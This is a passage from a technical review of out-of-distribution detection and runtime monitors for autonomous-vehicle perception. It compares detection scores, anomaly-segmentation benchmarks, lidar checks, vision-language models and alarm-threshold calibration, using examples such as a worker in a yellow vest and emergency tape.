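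### How the scores compare

Sun and colleagues tested four of these scores on the same CIFAR-10 classifier. The table shows the share of unfamiliar images that each score missed when set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

| Score | House numbers | Textures | Places | Average over five sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 59.7% | 66.5% | 62.5% | 57.7% |
| Energy | 54.4% | 55.2% | 42.8% | 38.0% |
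| Mahalanobis distance | 9.2% | 23.2% | 83.5% | 37.9% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 28.0% | 26.7% | 47.8% | 29.2% |

Energy and Mahalanobis distance perform about equally well on average but fail on different images. Mahalanobis distance caught nine in ten house numbers but missed more than eight in ten pictures of places. A developer who knew only the averages could choose a score that misses nearly all instances of the hazard they need to detect.

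*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tested nearly 40 methods on ImageNet and found that none performed best on every data set. Li and colleagues tested four scores based on classifier output on 14 ImageNet models, including recent large ones, using three sets of unfamiliar images. At the same 95% setting, the softmax score missed 66.5% of the unfamiliar images on average, and the other three scores, including energy, each missed more than 60%. The newer output scores have therefore improved little on the 2016 softmax baseline on harder data.

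*When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) examined classifiers trained on partly wrong labels, which any large driving data set will contain. Low-confidence mistakes made up 93.2% of their errors on familiar classes, and these mistakes had about the same energy as unfamiliar images. This overlap counts as confusion on a benchmark, but it is partly a benefit in a vehicle, because an alarm about a misclassified pedestrian is useful whatever the cause.

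None of these results comes from a test on construction workers or tape, and most come from small photographs of single objects. The results can help a developer shortlist scores, but the final choice requires test images from the road.

### Why a new attribute is harder than a new class

Zhang and colleagues count a known class as familiar even when its appearance changes, so an ideal monitor would not flag a blurry dog. Under the same rule, flagging a person for wearing a yellow vest would be an error, and the standard benchmark therefore favors scores that are unaffected by clothing. Zhang and colleagues also tested whether scores can flag new classes without flagging changed appearances, and found this a significant challenge for every current approach.

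If the network's features discard colour, a worker in yellow produces the same features as a colleague in blue. The monitor doesn't flag the worker, but the classifier still outputs "person", so there is no error to catch. The danger arises when the features keep colour and the classifier uses it as evidence for another class.

In a simplified network with two features, one for an upright human shape and one for warning colours, people cluster around (5, 0) and signs around (0, 5). A worker in yellow lands at (5, 5), in an empty region 5 units from the centre of each group, so a distance score can flag the worker as unfamiliar.

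But if nobody in the training data wears yellow, colour alone separates people from signs perfectly, and nothing in training makes the network keep the shape feature. With colour as the only feature, people are at 0 and both the signs and the worker are at 5, so the worker's distance from the centre of the signs is zero. Real networks keep more than one feature, but training still tends to drop other features when one cue is enough to get the training labels right.

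The same failure can occur with the kangaroo, but more differences could reveal it as unfamiliar. A new kind of object usually differs from every known class in shape, texture and size, and the features may preserve one of those differences. A worker in yellow differs from other workers only in color, and that color resembles a sign's.

### The "wrong questions" objection

Li and colleagues argue that this weakness is built into the approach. A score based on classifier output measures whether the model is unsure which known label to choose, while a distance score measures whether the features are unusual. Neither measures whether the input came from a different distribution, and the researchers say that no adjustment to the formula can fix this.

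They support this with experiments on each type of score. They trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The classifier didn't need features that distinguish cats from dogs to tell cats from aeroplanes and trucks, and its features for the two animals overlapped almost completely. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than the 0.5 expected by chance. Another small network, trained only on cars and trucks, labelled dogs as trucks with the same high confidence it gave to real trucks.

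Uncertainty can also make familiar input look unfamiliar. Some ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label is correct and the model's uncertainty is appropriate. The output scores separated these familiar images from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The distant pedestrian in the worked example poses the same problem.

Even when the features contain the relevant difference, a distance score may fail to flag it. With 512 independent, bell-shaped features, the squared Mahalanobis distance of a familiar crop averages 512, with a standard deviation of 32. Suppose the worker's colour feature contributes 36, the extreme value from the earlier example, while the worker's other features are ordinary. The total rises to about 547, only 1.1 standard deviations above average, so a threshold that passes 95% of familiar crops would also pass this one.

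Li and colleagues measured this effect on four ImageNet models. Keeping only the most informative combinations of features raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But they needed the unfamiliar images to find those combinations, and the best combinations for one set of images made the score worse on others.

Their argument against density models starts from Bayes' rule. The odds that an image is unfamiliar depend on a ratio:

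p(x | unfamiliar) ÷ p(x | familiar)

A density model supplies only the denominator of the ratio. To fill in the numerator, the developer must make an assumption about what the vehicle will meet, which is the information that was already missing.

### Limits on what a monitor can learn

Theoretical work supports part of this pessimism. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024) studies OOD detection using probably approximately correct (PAC) learning theory. A problem is PAC learnable if some procedure, given enough examples, gets as close as desired to the best achievable result with high probability. The paper identifies a condition that OOD detection must meet to be learnable, and uses this condition to prove that detection cannot be learned in several settings.

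An invented case, much simpler than the theorems, shows where the difficulty comes from. Two cities supply identical training images, which include a few distant signs that look like yellow smudges. In the first city, nothing unfamiliar looks like that, so the best monitor lets smudges pass. In the second, nearly every unfamiliar object is a distant worker in yellow who looks exactly like those signs, so the best monitor flags smudges. A monitor built only from the training images is the same in both cities, so in at least one of them it performs far worse than the best monitor.

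Fang and colleagues point out that some of the conditions behind their impossibility theorems may not hold in practice. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) weakens the results further. Uniform learnability requires one number of examples to be enough for every case under consideration, while non-uniform learnability lets the number depend on the case. Under the non-uniform definition, several negative results become positive, and Garov and Chaudhuri give algorithms for all the learnable cases.

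Neither paper shows whether a monitor can flag a worker in a yellow vest. Close up, a worker and a sign look nothing alike, so the argument about the two cities does not apply to the images. It can still apply to the features if the network has given the worker the same features as the signs. Adding more training images without yellow clothing would not correct that.

### The replies, tried on a yellow vest

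Energy and Mahalanobis distance fail on different images, so scores can be combined to cover more cases. Li and colleagues added a distance score to the softmax score. The sum helped on textures but gave no clear advantage on two other datasets. For the worker mistaken for a sign, the combined score would also look normal, because confidence is high and the distance is short.

Ensembles do better in principle, because networks that learned different shortcuts would disagree on unfamiliar input. Li and colleagues object that disagreement shrinks as familiar data accumulate, even though unfamiliar objects become no rarer. In their experiment, which trained a single layer on top of fixed features, detection got worse as the training set grew. This result is less convincing for full networks, which can keep disagreeing about inputs unlike any in the training data. Ensembles still fail on the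 vest, however, if yellow is the easiest cue and every network learns it.

An extra class for "anything else" would address the objection, but how well it works depends on the examples used to train it. Li and colleagues trained a model to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. It rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed to reject hamsters and mice. Workers in yellow look far more like people and signs than like random objects, so a model with an extra class would probably assign them to a known class too.

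The most promising response is to use larger models trained on more varied images. Such a model has had to tell more things apart, so its features are more likely to keep shape and colour separate, as in the two-feature example. Li and colleagues agree that this kind of training generally helps. They also tested whether a simple classifier, trained on familiar and unfamiliar examples, could tell the two apart from the features alone. Even with the largest model, trained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC was more than 5 percentage points below a perfect score on a set of unfamiliar images close to the familiar ones. They call this shortfall irreducible error, but that term is too strong because they used a linear classifier on the last layer of features. A curved boundary might separate the examples better, and so might features from earlier layers, which Lee and colleagues found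 often give better scores than the last layer.

Features that preserve colour also make purple coats, striped umbrellas and painted vans look unfamiliar, although the detector handles most of them correctly. Someone therefore has to decide which differences the score should reflect. Li and colleagues make a related point with an imagined data set of 1,000 dog breeds and 10 cat breeds. A density model that tracks breeds will rate any dog as about 100 times less typical than any cat, which is useless for finding other animals.

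To flag a worker in a yellow vest, a developer could count how often each class appears with each colour and raise an alarm on rare pairs. "Person, yellow" would trigger the alarm. But if the classifier mistakes the worker for a sign, the pair becomes "sign, yellow", which is common and raises no alarm. The check therefore needs an independent source for the class, such as a second model trained on other data or a human-sized moving shape in the lidar data.

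The last reply is to abandon the original question. Guérin and colleagues argue that a vehicle's monitor should catch errors, whether or not the input is unfamiliar. If so, it is reasonable to measure uncertainty about labels. This answers much of the objection for blurred or ambiguous crops, but not for the worker in the example, because the classifier mislabels the worker with 0.936 confidence.

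A developer can use the recoloured images from the diagnosis of a miss to test, with little effort, whether a candidate score responds enough to clothing colour. The images in each pair differ only in the colour of the vest, and the developer computes the score for both. If turning the vest yellow changes the detector's answer from "person" to "sign" but moves the score by less than it varies among ordinary pedestrians, no threshold will make the score useful for this failure. Repeating the test with a purple coat that the detector handles correctly shows how many false alarms a more colour-sensitive score would cause.

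## Catching objects the detector never reported

Most of the scores in the previous section can only be computed for a box the detector has reported, so a monitor that relies on them cannot flag a worker in yellow whom the detector mistakes for background.

*Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such a monitor can overlook. The researchers trained VOS, an established method that teaches a detector to separate familiar boxes from unfamiliar ones, on images with seven ordinary street classes. On RoadObstacle, a set of photographs of objects lying on roads, VOS found 16 of 557 objects because it proposed very few boxes. A plain detector trained on the same images found 142 when the researchers counted every box it drew, whatever the label, as a possible unknown object. On RoadAnomaly, a collection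 of web images that includes flocks of sheep, the plain detector found 445 of 731 objects, but it also drew 6,772 boxes that matched none of those objects.

A monitor could also examine the candidates that the detector discarded. In the two-stage design from the first section, the worker who scored 0.54 for background and 0.33 for "person" is still among the 300 or so candidates in the second stage. But nearly all the others really are background or duplicates, so this check would need its own strict filter. The check also cannot help if the first stage never proposed a candidate for the worker.

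### Scoring every pixel

A semantic segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel, so it can also give every pixel an OOD score, whether or not anything has drawn a box there. Mu, Chen and Xu (2026), in *LARAD*, start from a network that proposes a set of masks, which are soft outlines with a value between 0 and 1 at each pixel. Each mask q also has a probability for every known class. For one pixel, the calculation is:

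P(k) = Σ (value of mask q at the pixel) × (probability that mask q shows class k), summed over all masks

score = 1 − the largest P(k)

In an invented example, the road mask has a value of 0.98 at a pixel on clear asphalt, and the network gives this mask a 0.97 probability of showing road, so P(road) is 0.95 and the score is 0.05. On an unfamiliar object, the road mask falls to 0.2, and a weak "person" mask reaches 0.3 with a class probability of 0.6. The largest P(k) is then 0.19, and the score is 0.81. The values of P(k) need not add up to 1, so a pixel with a low value in every mask gets a high score. But a strip of tape only four pixels high may fall inside the road mask and score 0.05, like the asphalt around it.

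Raw score maps contain many false alarms, so recent methods add a second step to filter them out. Mu and colleagues mark every image patch with a score above 0.1 as suspicious. A small extra branch of the network processes only those patches and outlines the anomalies. The original network stays frozen, so its ordinary segmentation does not get worse.

Yan and Elger (2026), in *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving*, look for holes in the road mask instead. They fill in the mask's outline and treat any area this adds as a candidate. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, then compares each candidate with descriptions of 19 known classes. If CLIP's confidence in any class exceeds 0.8, the candidate gets an anomaly score of 0.05; otherwise it gets 0.99.

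This filter could suppress the alarm for a worker the detector missed. A worker on the road leaves a hole in the road mask, CLIP recognises a person, and the score drops to 0.05, on the assumption that another part of the system has already detected the person. A developer could reverse this and raise an alarm whenever CLIP recognises a person where the detector reported no box.

### How the road-anomaly benchmarks work

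The benchmarks are small. As Yan and Elger describe them, the main ones are:

- Fishyscapes LostAndFound, with 100 validation photographs of real objects on roads
- Fishyscapes Static, with 30 validation images made by pasting objects from another photo collection into street scenes
- SegmentMeIfYouCan, with 100 test images of varied anomalies and another 327 of small obstacles, some at night or in bad weather
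- RoadAnomaly, with 60 images of things like animals, rocks and debris

Researchers using these sets count an object as an anomaly if it doesn't belong to any known class. Flagging a person in yellow would therefore count as a false alarm, as it would in the image benchmarks.

The table gives average precision in per cent for five methods, from the comparisons by Mu and colleagues. LARAD is their own.

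| Method | SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomalies | SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacles | RoadAnomaly | LostAndFound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBAL (2022) | 49.1 | 5.0 | 45.1 | – |
| RbA (2023) | 90.9 | 91.8 | 85.4 | 70.8 |
| UNO (2024) | 96.3 | 93.2 | 88.5 | 74.8 |
| PixOOD (2026) | 68.9 | 88.9 | 96.4 | 93.6 |
| LARAD (2026) | 96.6 | 90.6 | 94.1 | 77.8 |

Scores have risen sharply since 2022, but no method is best on every benchmark. PixOOD, for example, is far ahead on LostAndFound but does much worse than other methods on the varied anomalies. Mu and colleagues attribute LARAD's weaker result on LostAndFound to its reliance on scene layout, which makes it less sensitive to very small, isolated obstacles.

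These scores count pixels, which favours large objects. If the test images contain a cow that covers 90,000 pixels and a strip of tape that covers 1,500, a method that outlines the cow perfectly and misses the tape still finds 98% of the anomalous pixels. A low false alarm rate can also mean many wrongly flagged pixels. When LARAD catches 95% of the anomalous pixels in the first column's test, it wrongly flags 2.5% of ordinary ones, which could be as many as 23,000 in an image of 1280 by 720 pixels.

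Mu and colleagues argue that most methods learn to flag unusual textures because their training images contain objects pasted in from unrelated photographs. These methods struggle with ordinary objects in the wrong place, such as a traffic cone in the middle of a lane. To train LARAD, the researchers therefore copied background objects from street scenes onto the road in the same scenes, and people removed the implausible results, leaving more than 6,000 images in which only the object's position was wrong.

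The same recipe could produce training images of taped-off lanes, although a convincing strip of tape has to hang from something at both ends.

### Predicting the detector's misses

A monitor can also learn from the detector's past mistakes. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) ran a detector on labelled photographs and marked a photograph unsafe if the detector missed at least one person. They then trained a monitor to predict that mark from two descriptions of the photograph.

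One description comes from the detector's own internal features at three scales. The other comes from DINO, a general image model trained without labels, which summarises the whole image in 768 numbers. A small network condenses each description into a list of 64 numbers, d for the detector and g for the general model, and the monitor computes how closely the two lists point in the same direction:

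similarity = (d · g) ÷ (‖d‖ × ‖g‖)

Training pushes the similarity up for safe images and down for unsafe ones. The monitor raises an alarm when the similarity falls below 0.843, a threshold chosen to reject 5% of safe images. Two random lists of 64 numbers are almost never that similar, so the researchers expect an alarm by default when an input confuses either model.

The test of the monitor used 2,693 photographs containing 10,777 people. The detector missed 35.7% of the people overall, and 15.5% of those in the photographs that the monitor accepted. The rate fell only because the monitor set the worst images aside. The monitor doesn't find the missed people, and its alarm doesn't show where in the image they are.

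Three standard OOD scores, including nearest-neighbour distance, raised the figure to at most 65.5%. Their AUROC for telling safe images from unsafe ones was between 0.52 and 0.55, hardly better than chance, while the new monitor reached 0.93. This strongly supports Guérin and colleagues' argument that unfamiliarity and error differ, because the detector missed these people in ordinary photographs. But the comparison is uneven, because the new monitor learned from labelled failures and the OOD scores did not. A classifier that had the same labels but used only the general model's description reached 69.1%, so most of the gain seems to come from combining the two descriptions.

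The advantage shrinks when the images change. In rain, snow and fog, the monitor raised the share of people found from 66.1% to 71.4%. Averaged over six kinds of changed image, including cartoons and sketches, the share rose from 29.1% to 34.2%. The paper's conclusion gives about 85% for both familiar and new kinds of image, but its results for the new kinds contradict that figure.

Part of the gain may also come from recognising crowds. If a detector misses each person with a probability of 10%, a photograph of one person is unsafe 10% of the time and a photograph of ten people 65% of the time. A monitor that rejected crowded scenes would do quite well on this test but be useless for a lone worker on an empty street. A developer can check for this by comparing results among images with the same number of people.

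The monitor could catch a worker in yellow if the general model's single summary of the whole image reflects a person and the detector's features do not. This is plausible for a worker close to the camera, but the summary may not reflect one who fills a few dozen pixels. To catch missed tape, the developer would first have to label tape in the training images and then train the monitor to predict when the detector misses it.

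Running the second model adds substantial computation, and Zimmermann and colleagues leave measuring the delay to future work. They suggest running the check on only some frames. At ten frames per second, checking every fifth frame leaves half a second between checks, during which a car at 25 mph travels 5.6 m.

### Training on synthetic unknown objects

Ilyas and colleagues changed the detector itself to address objects that get no box. They added one class for unknown objects and generated examples for it.

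The researchers asked ChatGPT for objects that would be unusual in a street scene and got a list of 90, mostly animals, household goods and debris. They used an image generator to paint these into street photographs, either in place of a known object or on an empty stretch of road. The generator sometimes failed to add the requested object, so they used a second model, Grounding DINO, to check the results and draw a tight box around each new object. Where the generator had painted another car instead, they restored the original image, and where nothing had appeared, they deleted the box. The main training set had 10,702 images, with 82,197 known objects and 15,604 unknown ones.

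The table compares a detector trained this way with the plain detector from the start of this section. False boxes are those that matched none of the unknown objects.

| Test set | Plain detector: found | Plain detector: false boxes | With synthetic unknowns: found | With synthetic unknowns: false boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadObstacle | 142 of 557 | 144 | 474 of 557 | 471 |
| RoadAnomaly | 445 of 731 | 6,772 | 419 of 731 | 1,222 |
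| LostAndFound | 553 of 1,928 | 3,932 | 1,245 of 1,928 | 2,565 |

The share of objects found rose from 25% to 85% on RoadObstacle. It fell slightly on RoadAnomaly, but the number of false boxes dropped by more than four-fifths. On all three sets, about half or more of the boxes labelled "unknown" were still wrong, too many for a vehicle to brake for each one.

Adding the extra class modestly reduced average precision over the seven known classes, from 40.8 to 38.8. Precision fell by 0.9 points for pedestrians and 3.5 for bicycles, and the losses were largest for rare classes whose examples the generator had painted over. The method adds almost no computation while driving because it doesn't need a separate monitor.

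The quality of the labels mattered far more than the number of examples. Without the tightened boxes, average precision on RoadObstacle was 1.3 instead of 46.9, whereas a quarter of the edited images gave most of the benefit. In another test, leaving 2,741 painted objects unlabelled reduced average precision on RoadAnomaly from 26.0 to 20.0. This supports the earlier warning against adding pictures of tape without labelling it.

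The detector also learned to generalize beyond the kinds of object on the list. Twenty of the 90 kinds appear in the test sets, and removing them from training lowered one detector's score by at most 1.5 points. A second detector lost 3.6 points on LostAndFound, but it lost 4.1 when the researchers removed 20 unrelated kinds instead. The variety of training objects therefore seems to matter more than whether they match the test objects.

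This might help protect a worker in yellow, because a detector that has learned to box almost anything standing on a road could report the worker as "unknown" instead of treating them as background. The planner could then avoid the worker as an obstacle, but it couldn't predict their movements as it would a person's. The method is less likely to help with tape, because the list doesn't include it and all 90 items are compact objects, unlike a strip that is 400 pixels long and a few pixels high. A developer considering adding tape to the list would do better to give it its own label.

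### Finding occupied space without naming it

Lidar allows a check that needs no object classes. The software removes the points that belong to the road surface, divides the space ahead into cells, and marks any cell that still contains points as occupied. A monitor can then compare the occupied cells with the detector's boxes and raise an alarm when a cluster of occupied cells has no matching box.

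This works well for a worker in yellow. The lidar assumed in the section on tape has rows of beams 14 cm apart at a distance of 40 m, so about 12 rows hit a worker 1.7 m tall. The colour of the vest barely matters, although its reflective strips can disturb the distance readings, as they did for the orchard robot.

A network can also learn to find objects without naming them. Taha, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting What Matters*, trained one on camera and lidar data to put a box around every object and label it only as harmful or harmless. An object counts as harmful if enough of its base lies inside a zone ahead of the car. The zone turns with the steering angle, and its length depends on speed:

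length in metres = 2 × speed in metres per second + a minimum safe distance

At 25 mph (11.2 metres per second), the zone is 22 m long plus the safe distance, so it reaches slightly beyond the 21 m the car in the earlier example needs to stop.

The researchers trained the network on 33,802 simulated scenes and tested it on 6,351 others, which contained 11 kinds of object absent from the training scenes, such as a barrel, a mailbox and a construction cone. For harmful objects, average precision was 0.71 for the new kinds and 0.74 for the familiar ones. These figures exclude boxes drawn around nothing. When those boxes were counted as errors, average precision for the new kinds fell from 0.71 to 0.65 for harmful objects and from 0.73 to 0.35 for harmless ones.

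The small gap between new and familiar objects is encouraging, but the test was easy. It ran entirely in a simulator, and the new objects were solid and free-standing, much like the street furniture in the training scenes. Unlike the simple count of occupied cells, the network has to learn what an object looks like, so it can still miss one. The definition of harm is also crude, because a worker standing just outside the zone counts as harmless even when about to step in.

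Real lidar data are also harder to interpret than simulated data. Li and colleagues note in their review of 3D applications that real scans are sparse, incomplete and variable in density, which makes familiar and unfamiliar shapes harder to tell apart. Taha and colleagues found no multi-sensor data set designed for testing the detection of unfamiliar objects in 3D, so they built one.

Tape gives an occupancy check far fewer lidar points than a worker does. At 40 m, it may intercept only one or two rows of beams, or none. Software that discards isolated points to avoid braking for leaves, rain or steam may discard the tape as well. Radar is unlikely to help, because thin plastic reflects little of its signal. Even when the check detects the tape as an obstacle, it stops doing so once the tape falls to the ground, even if the road is still closed.

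### Asking a general model

A model trained on a broad range of images and text may recognise objects that are not labelled in any driving data set. For example, an open-vocabulary detector takes its classes from a text prompt, so a developer can add "caution tape" without retraining it.

Prompting works fairly well for debris on an empty road. An open-vocabulary detector previously had the best results on the benchmark used by Ilyas and colleagues, with an average precision of 48.5 on RoadObstacle and 22.7 on both RoadAnomaly and Fishyscapes. Fine-tuning on synthetic unknown objects raised the best scores to 57.6, 29.4 and 39.2, respectively. A prompt also has to name the hazard, so the detector can find emergency tape only if someone thought to include it.

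Work zones have proved much harder. *ROADWork Dataset* (Ghosh, Tamburo and colleagues, 2024) describes 7,416 hand-labelled images from 18 US cities. The labels cover 4,060 workers and 20,261 cones, as well as barriers, fences, drums, signs, work vehicles and police officers, but there is no class for tape. Nearly all the images show daytime and good weather, so they can't fill the empty cells for night or rain in a coverage table.

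Two open-vocabulary models scored an average precision of 2.9 and 4.2 on these objects. A conventional detector trained on the data set scored 29.9, and 30.4 when the researchers also pasted extra copies of labelled objects into the training images. Both scores are about 26 points higher than that of the better open-vocabulary model. (The 32.2-point gain mentioned earlier comes from another version of the paper.) The trained detector was still weak on small objects, scoring 16 compared with 44 on large ones.

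The data set also helped the researchers find more work zones. In BDD100K, the trained detector identified 411 images as showing work zones, and 85% of them did. One of the general models identified 32, and about half of those were correct.

These general models date from 2022 and 2023, and such models have improved a great deal since, so the low scores are a poor guide to what a current model can do. The scores still show that wide training on internet data doesn't guarantee coverage of work zones, so a developer should test the chosen model on labelled work-zone images before relying on it.

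### An open question and a narrow one

A vision-language model, which generates text answers to questions about images, is the only one of these methods that can infer what emergency tape means as well as find it. When asked whether anything ahead looks unusual or closed off, it might answer that tape runs from a pole to a police car and that the lane is closed.

Early results were poor. Ghosh and colleagues asked LLaVA, a model from 2023, to describe work zones. Many of its sentences were uninformative or untrue, and it scored 9.9 out of 100 on SPICE, which measures how well the objects and relationships in a description match those in a human one. Training on the data set raised the score to 42.7, but the model still described objects that were not there. Giving it the list of objects found by the trained detector raised the score to 46.6 and made these errors much rarer. Relying on that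 list is a drawback for a monitor, because a worker the detector misses may also be missing from the description.

Whether a model mentions a hazard also depends on how the question is worded. In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) tested whether models leave out a hazard when their task is about something else. In 36 written driving scenes, each with a lead vehicle and an unrelated hazard such as a child entering the road, four models mentioned the hazard almost every time when asked to report all hazards. When asked only for the lead vehicle's status, they mentioned it in 58% to 97% of scenes, depending on the model. When told to report the lead vehicle and nothing else, they mentioned it in 8% to 33%.

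The last result is the least surprising, because the models were following an instruction. Shin replies that people who miss something obvious while counting basketball passes are also following an instruction. The result with the ordinary question is more worrying for a developer, because that question included no instruction to leave anything out.

The driving scenes were text, so they don't show what would happen with camera images. Shin tested images, but mostly chest X-rays with an artificial object added. GPT-4o mentioned a yellow star in 96% of images when asked to describe everything, and in none when asked to count ribs. Newer models were not reliably better. In written medical cases, GPT-5 left out the critical finding in every valid answer to a narrow question, while Claude Opus 4.8 reported it in at least 83% of cases.

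Subtle findings were also omitted more often than dramatic ones like a child in the road. If that pattern holds for street images, a model would probably leave out a strip of tape at the edge of the picture.

Shin's remedy is a second model that receives the same input and the first model's report, then looks for anything important that the report omitted. It recovered every missing finding in 24 medical cases, but it also raised a false alert in 3 of 24 cases that had nothing to find. At the same rate, a car that ran this check every ten seconds would get 45 false alerts an hour. The rate on the road could be very different, since these were a small number of medical cases, so a developer has to measure it before connecting such a monitor to the brakes.

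### The delay before an answer

A large model may take a second or more to answer, and the vehicle keeps moving while it waits. In the earlier example, a car at 25 mph that first registers tape at 40 m has 1.7 seconds before it must react. If the answer takes two seconds, the car is then less than 18 m from the tape and needs 21 m to stop. At 35 mph, it has only about a tenth of a second before it must react.

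A developer can reduce the problem by running a fast OOD score on every frame and sending only the suspicious frames to the large model. The car can slow down to give the model more time. But the large model never receives frames that score as normal, so it can't catch emergency tape if the tape's pixel scores blend in with the road's. Sending it a frame every second or two regardless of the score would partly fix this, but would require more computation and produce more false alerts.

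### Which method could catch which hazard

None of these studies reports results for workers in yellow or for emergency tape, so the entries below are inferences from how each method works and how it performed on other objects.

| Method | Worker in a yellow vest | Emergency tape | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel-level anomaly score | Possible, unless a filter suppresses everything that looks like a person | Possible at close range, but a thin strip can merge with the road | A segmentation network running on every frame, and false alarms on ordinary surfaces |
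| Miss prediction | Good prospects if the training images include similar misses | Only after the developer labels tape and trains the monitor on it | A second image model, a large set of labelled misses, and alarms without a location |
| Synthetic unknown objects | Possible, with the label "unknown" | Unlikely, because the painted objects are compact | Retraining the detector, slightly worse results on known classes, and many false boxes |
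| Lidar occupancy | Good prospects within the sensor's range | Unreliable, because few beams hit the tape and filters may discard them | A lidar, and alarms for harmless objects |
| Open-vocabulary detector | Good prospects if the model recognises workers from the prompt | Possible if the prompt names tape | A second detector, and no protection against hazards that nobody named |
| Vision-language model with an open question | Good prospects for a clearly visible worker | The best chance of recognising that the road is closed | A delay that may be too long at higher speeds, heavy computation, and false alerts |

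## Setting the alarm threshold and testing the monitor

With any detection method, a looser alarm threshold catches more unfamiliar input but also raises more false alarms. Nearly everything the monitor examines on an ordinary drive is familiar, so a false alarm rate that looks small in a paper can make the monitor unusable in a car.

### Alarm rates and rare events

Two rates describe a monitor at a given threshold:

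true alarm rate = alarms on unfamiliar input ÷ all unfamiliar input

false alarm rate = alarms on familiar input ÷ all familiar input

Papers also call the true alarm rate the detection rate or recall. The true and false alarm rates have to be read together, because a monitor that raises an alarm on everything has a true alarm rate of 100%. Neither rate depends on how common unfamiliar input is, so they don't show what share of alarms will be real. For now, we assume that the system handles all familiar input correctly and fails on everything unfamiliar.

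Suppose a monitor makes one decision a second, one input in 10,000 is truly unfamiliar, and the monitor has a true alarm rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 5%. An hour contains 3,600 decisions, of which 0.36 on average concern unfamiliar input:

real alarms per hour = 0.36 × 0.95 = 0.34

false alarms per hour = 3,599.64 × 0.05 = 180

The car would have a false alarm every 20 seconds, and only about 1 alarm in 530 would be real. To have just one false alarm in ten hours, which contain 36,000 decisions, it would need a false alarm rate of 1 in 36,000, or about 0.003%.

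Reaching that rate requires setting the threshold so that the monitor raises fewer alarms, which also lets more unfamiliar input through. The table shows this tradeoff for a hypothetical monitor. Its scores form two bell curves of equal width, one for familiar input and one for unfamiliar input, spaced to give the 95% and 5% above.

| False alarm rate | False alarms per hour | Unfamiliar input caught | Share of alarms that are real |
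|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 180 | 95% | 1 in 530 |
| 1% | 36 | 83% | 1 in 120 |
| 0.1% | 3.6 | 58% | 1 in 18 |
| 0.003% | 0.1 | 23% | 1 in 2.2 |

At the setting a vehicle could tolerate, this monitor misses more than three-quarters of what it is there to catch.

### What the standard metrics hide

The invented monitor has an AUROC of 0.99 in every row, because AUROC does not depend on the threshold. It is the area under the curve that plots the true alarm rate against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold. A vehicle can use only the thresholds with false alarm rates below about 0.003%, which occupy 0.003% of the plot's width and barely affect the area. As Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, a high AUROC suggests that a good threshold exists but does not ensure that it is easy to find.

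The other common metric, false alarms at 95% detection, uses a single point on the curve. Papers call it FPR95, for "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate", but differ in which input they count as positive. If unfamiliar input is positive, FPR95 is the share of familiar input that raises an alarm when the monitor catches 95% of unfamiliar input. Many papers, including *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), treat familiar input as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar input that passes as familiar when the monitor accepts 95% of familiar input.

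An FPR95 of 20% could therefore describe a monitor that catches 95% of hazards and raises 720 false alarms an hour, or one that catches 80% and raises 180. Neither reading shows how many hazards the monitor would catch if its threshold allowed only one false alarm in ten hours. A developer comparing monitors should ask for the true alarm rate at that threshold.

### Waiting for several alarms in a row

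A common way to reduce false alarms is to act only after several alarms in a row. If errors in successive decisions were independent, a monitor with a 5% false alarm rate would raise four false alarms in a row with a probability of 0.05⁴, or 1 in 160,000. At one decision a second, the system would act on a false alarm about once every 44 hours.

The fourth alarm comes three seconds after the first, and a car at 25 mph travels 34 m in that time. It then needs 21 m to stop, as in the earlier example, so the first alarm has to come at least 55 m before the hazard. Emergency tape is only about four pixels high at 40 m, and it is even smaller at 55 m.

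Faster decisions shorten this delay. At ten decisions a second, waiting for five alarms takes 0.4 seconds, during which the vehicle travels 4.5 m. Under the same assumption, this leaves one false alarm every 89 hours. The monitor also has to flag a real hazard in five consecutive frames. If it flags each frame independently with 95% probability, it flags all five frames in a given set 77% of the time.

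Treating frames as independent is a poor assumption at that speed, because a shadow that triggers a false alarm in one frame is still there a tenth of a second later. Suppose 5% of frames trigger false alarms, but each false alarm has a 90% chance of being followed by another in the next frame. The false alarms then arrive in about 180 bursts an hour. About two-thirds of the bursts last at least five frames, so the five-alarm rule leaves about 118 false alarms an hour. Reducing that to one in ten hours would require 73 consecutive alarms, which take 7.2 seconds, and the car travels 81 m in that time.

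The developer therefore has to measure how long false alarms last on recorded drives before choosing how many frames to require for an alarm. Adding a second monitor that makes different mistakes may help more than requiring further frames from the same camera. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes one monitor for a robot's observations and another for its planned actions. Requiring both to raise an alarm still caught 91% of failures, with a much lower rate of false alarms. In a car, the two monitors could be a pixel-level anomaly score and a lidar occupancy check for detecting a worker in yellow. For tape, requiring both would suppress real alarms whenever the lidar beams missed the strip.

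### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration sets a threshold from familiar data alone and gives a mathematical bound on false alarms. It works with any score:

1. Collect n familiar examples that played no part in training the detector or fitting the monitor.
2. Compute the OOD score of each, with higher scores for less familiar input.
3. Choose the highest acceptable false alarm rate, α.
4. For each new input, count the calibration examples that score at least as high. Call this number k, and compute p = (k + 1) ÷ (n + 1).
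5. Raise an alarm if p is at most α.

The bound requires the new input to be exchangeable with the calibration examples, meaning that every ordering of the n + 1 scores is equally likely. The score of a new familiar input is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking, so the chance that it lands in the top α is at most α. This holds however good or bad the score is, so even random scores would satisfy the bound, though they would detect almost no unfamiliar inputs.

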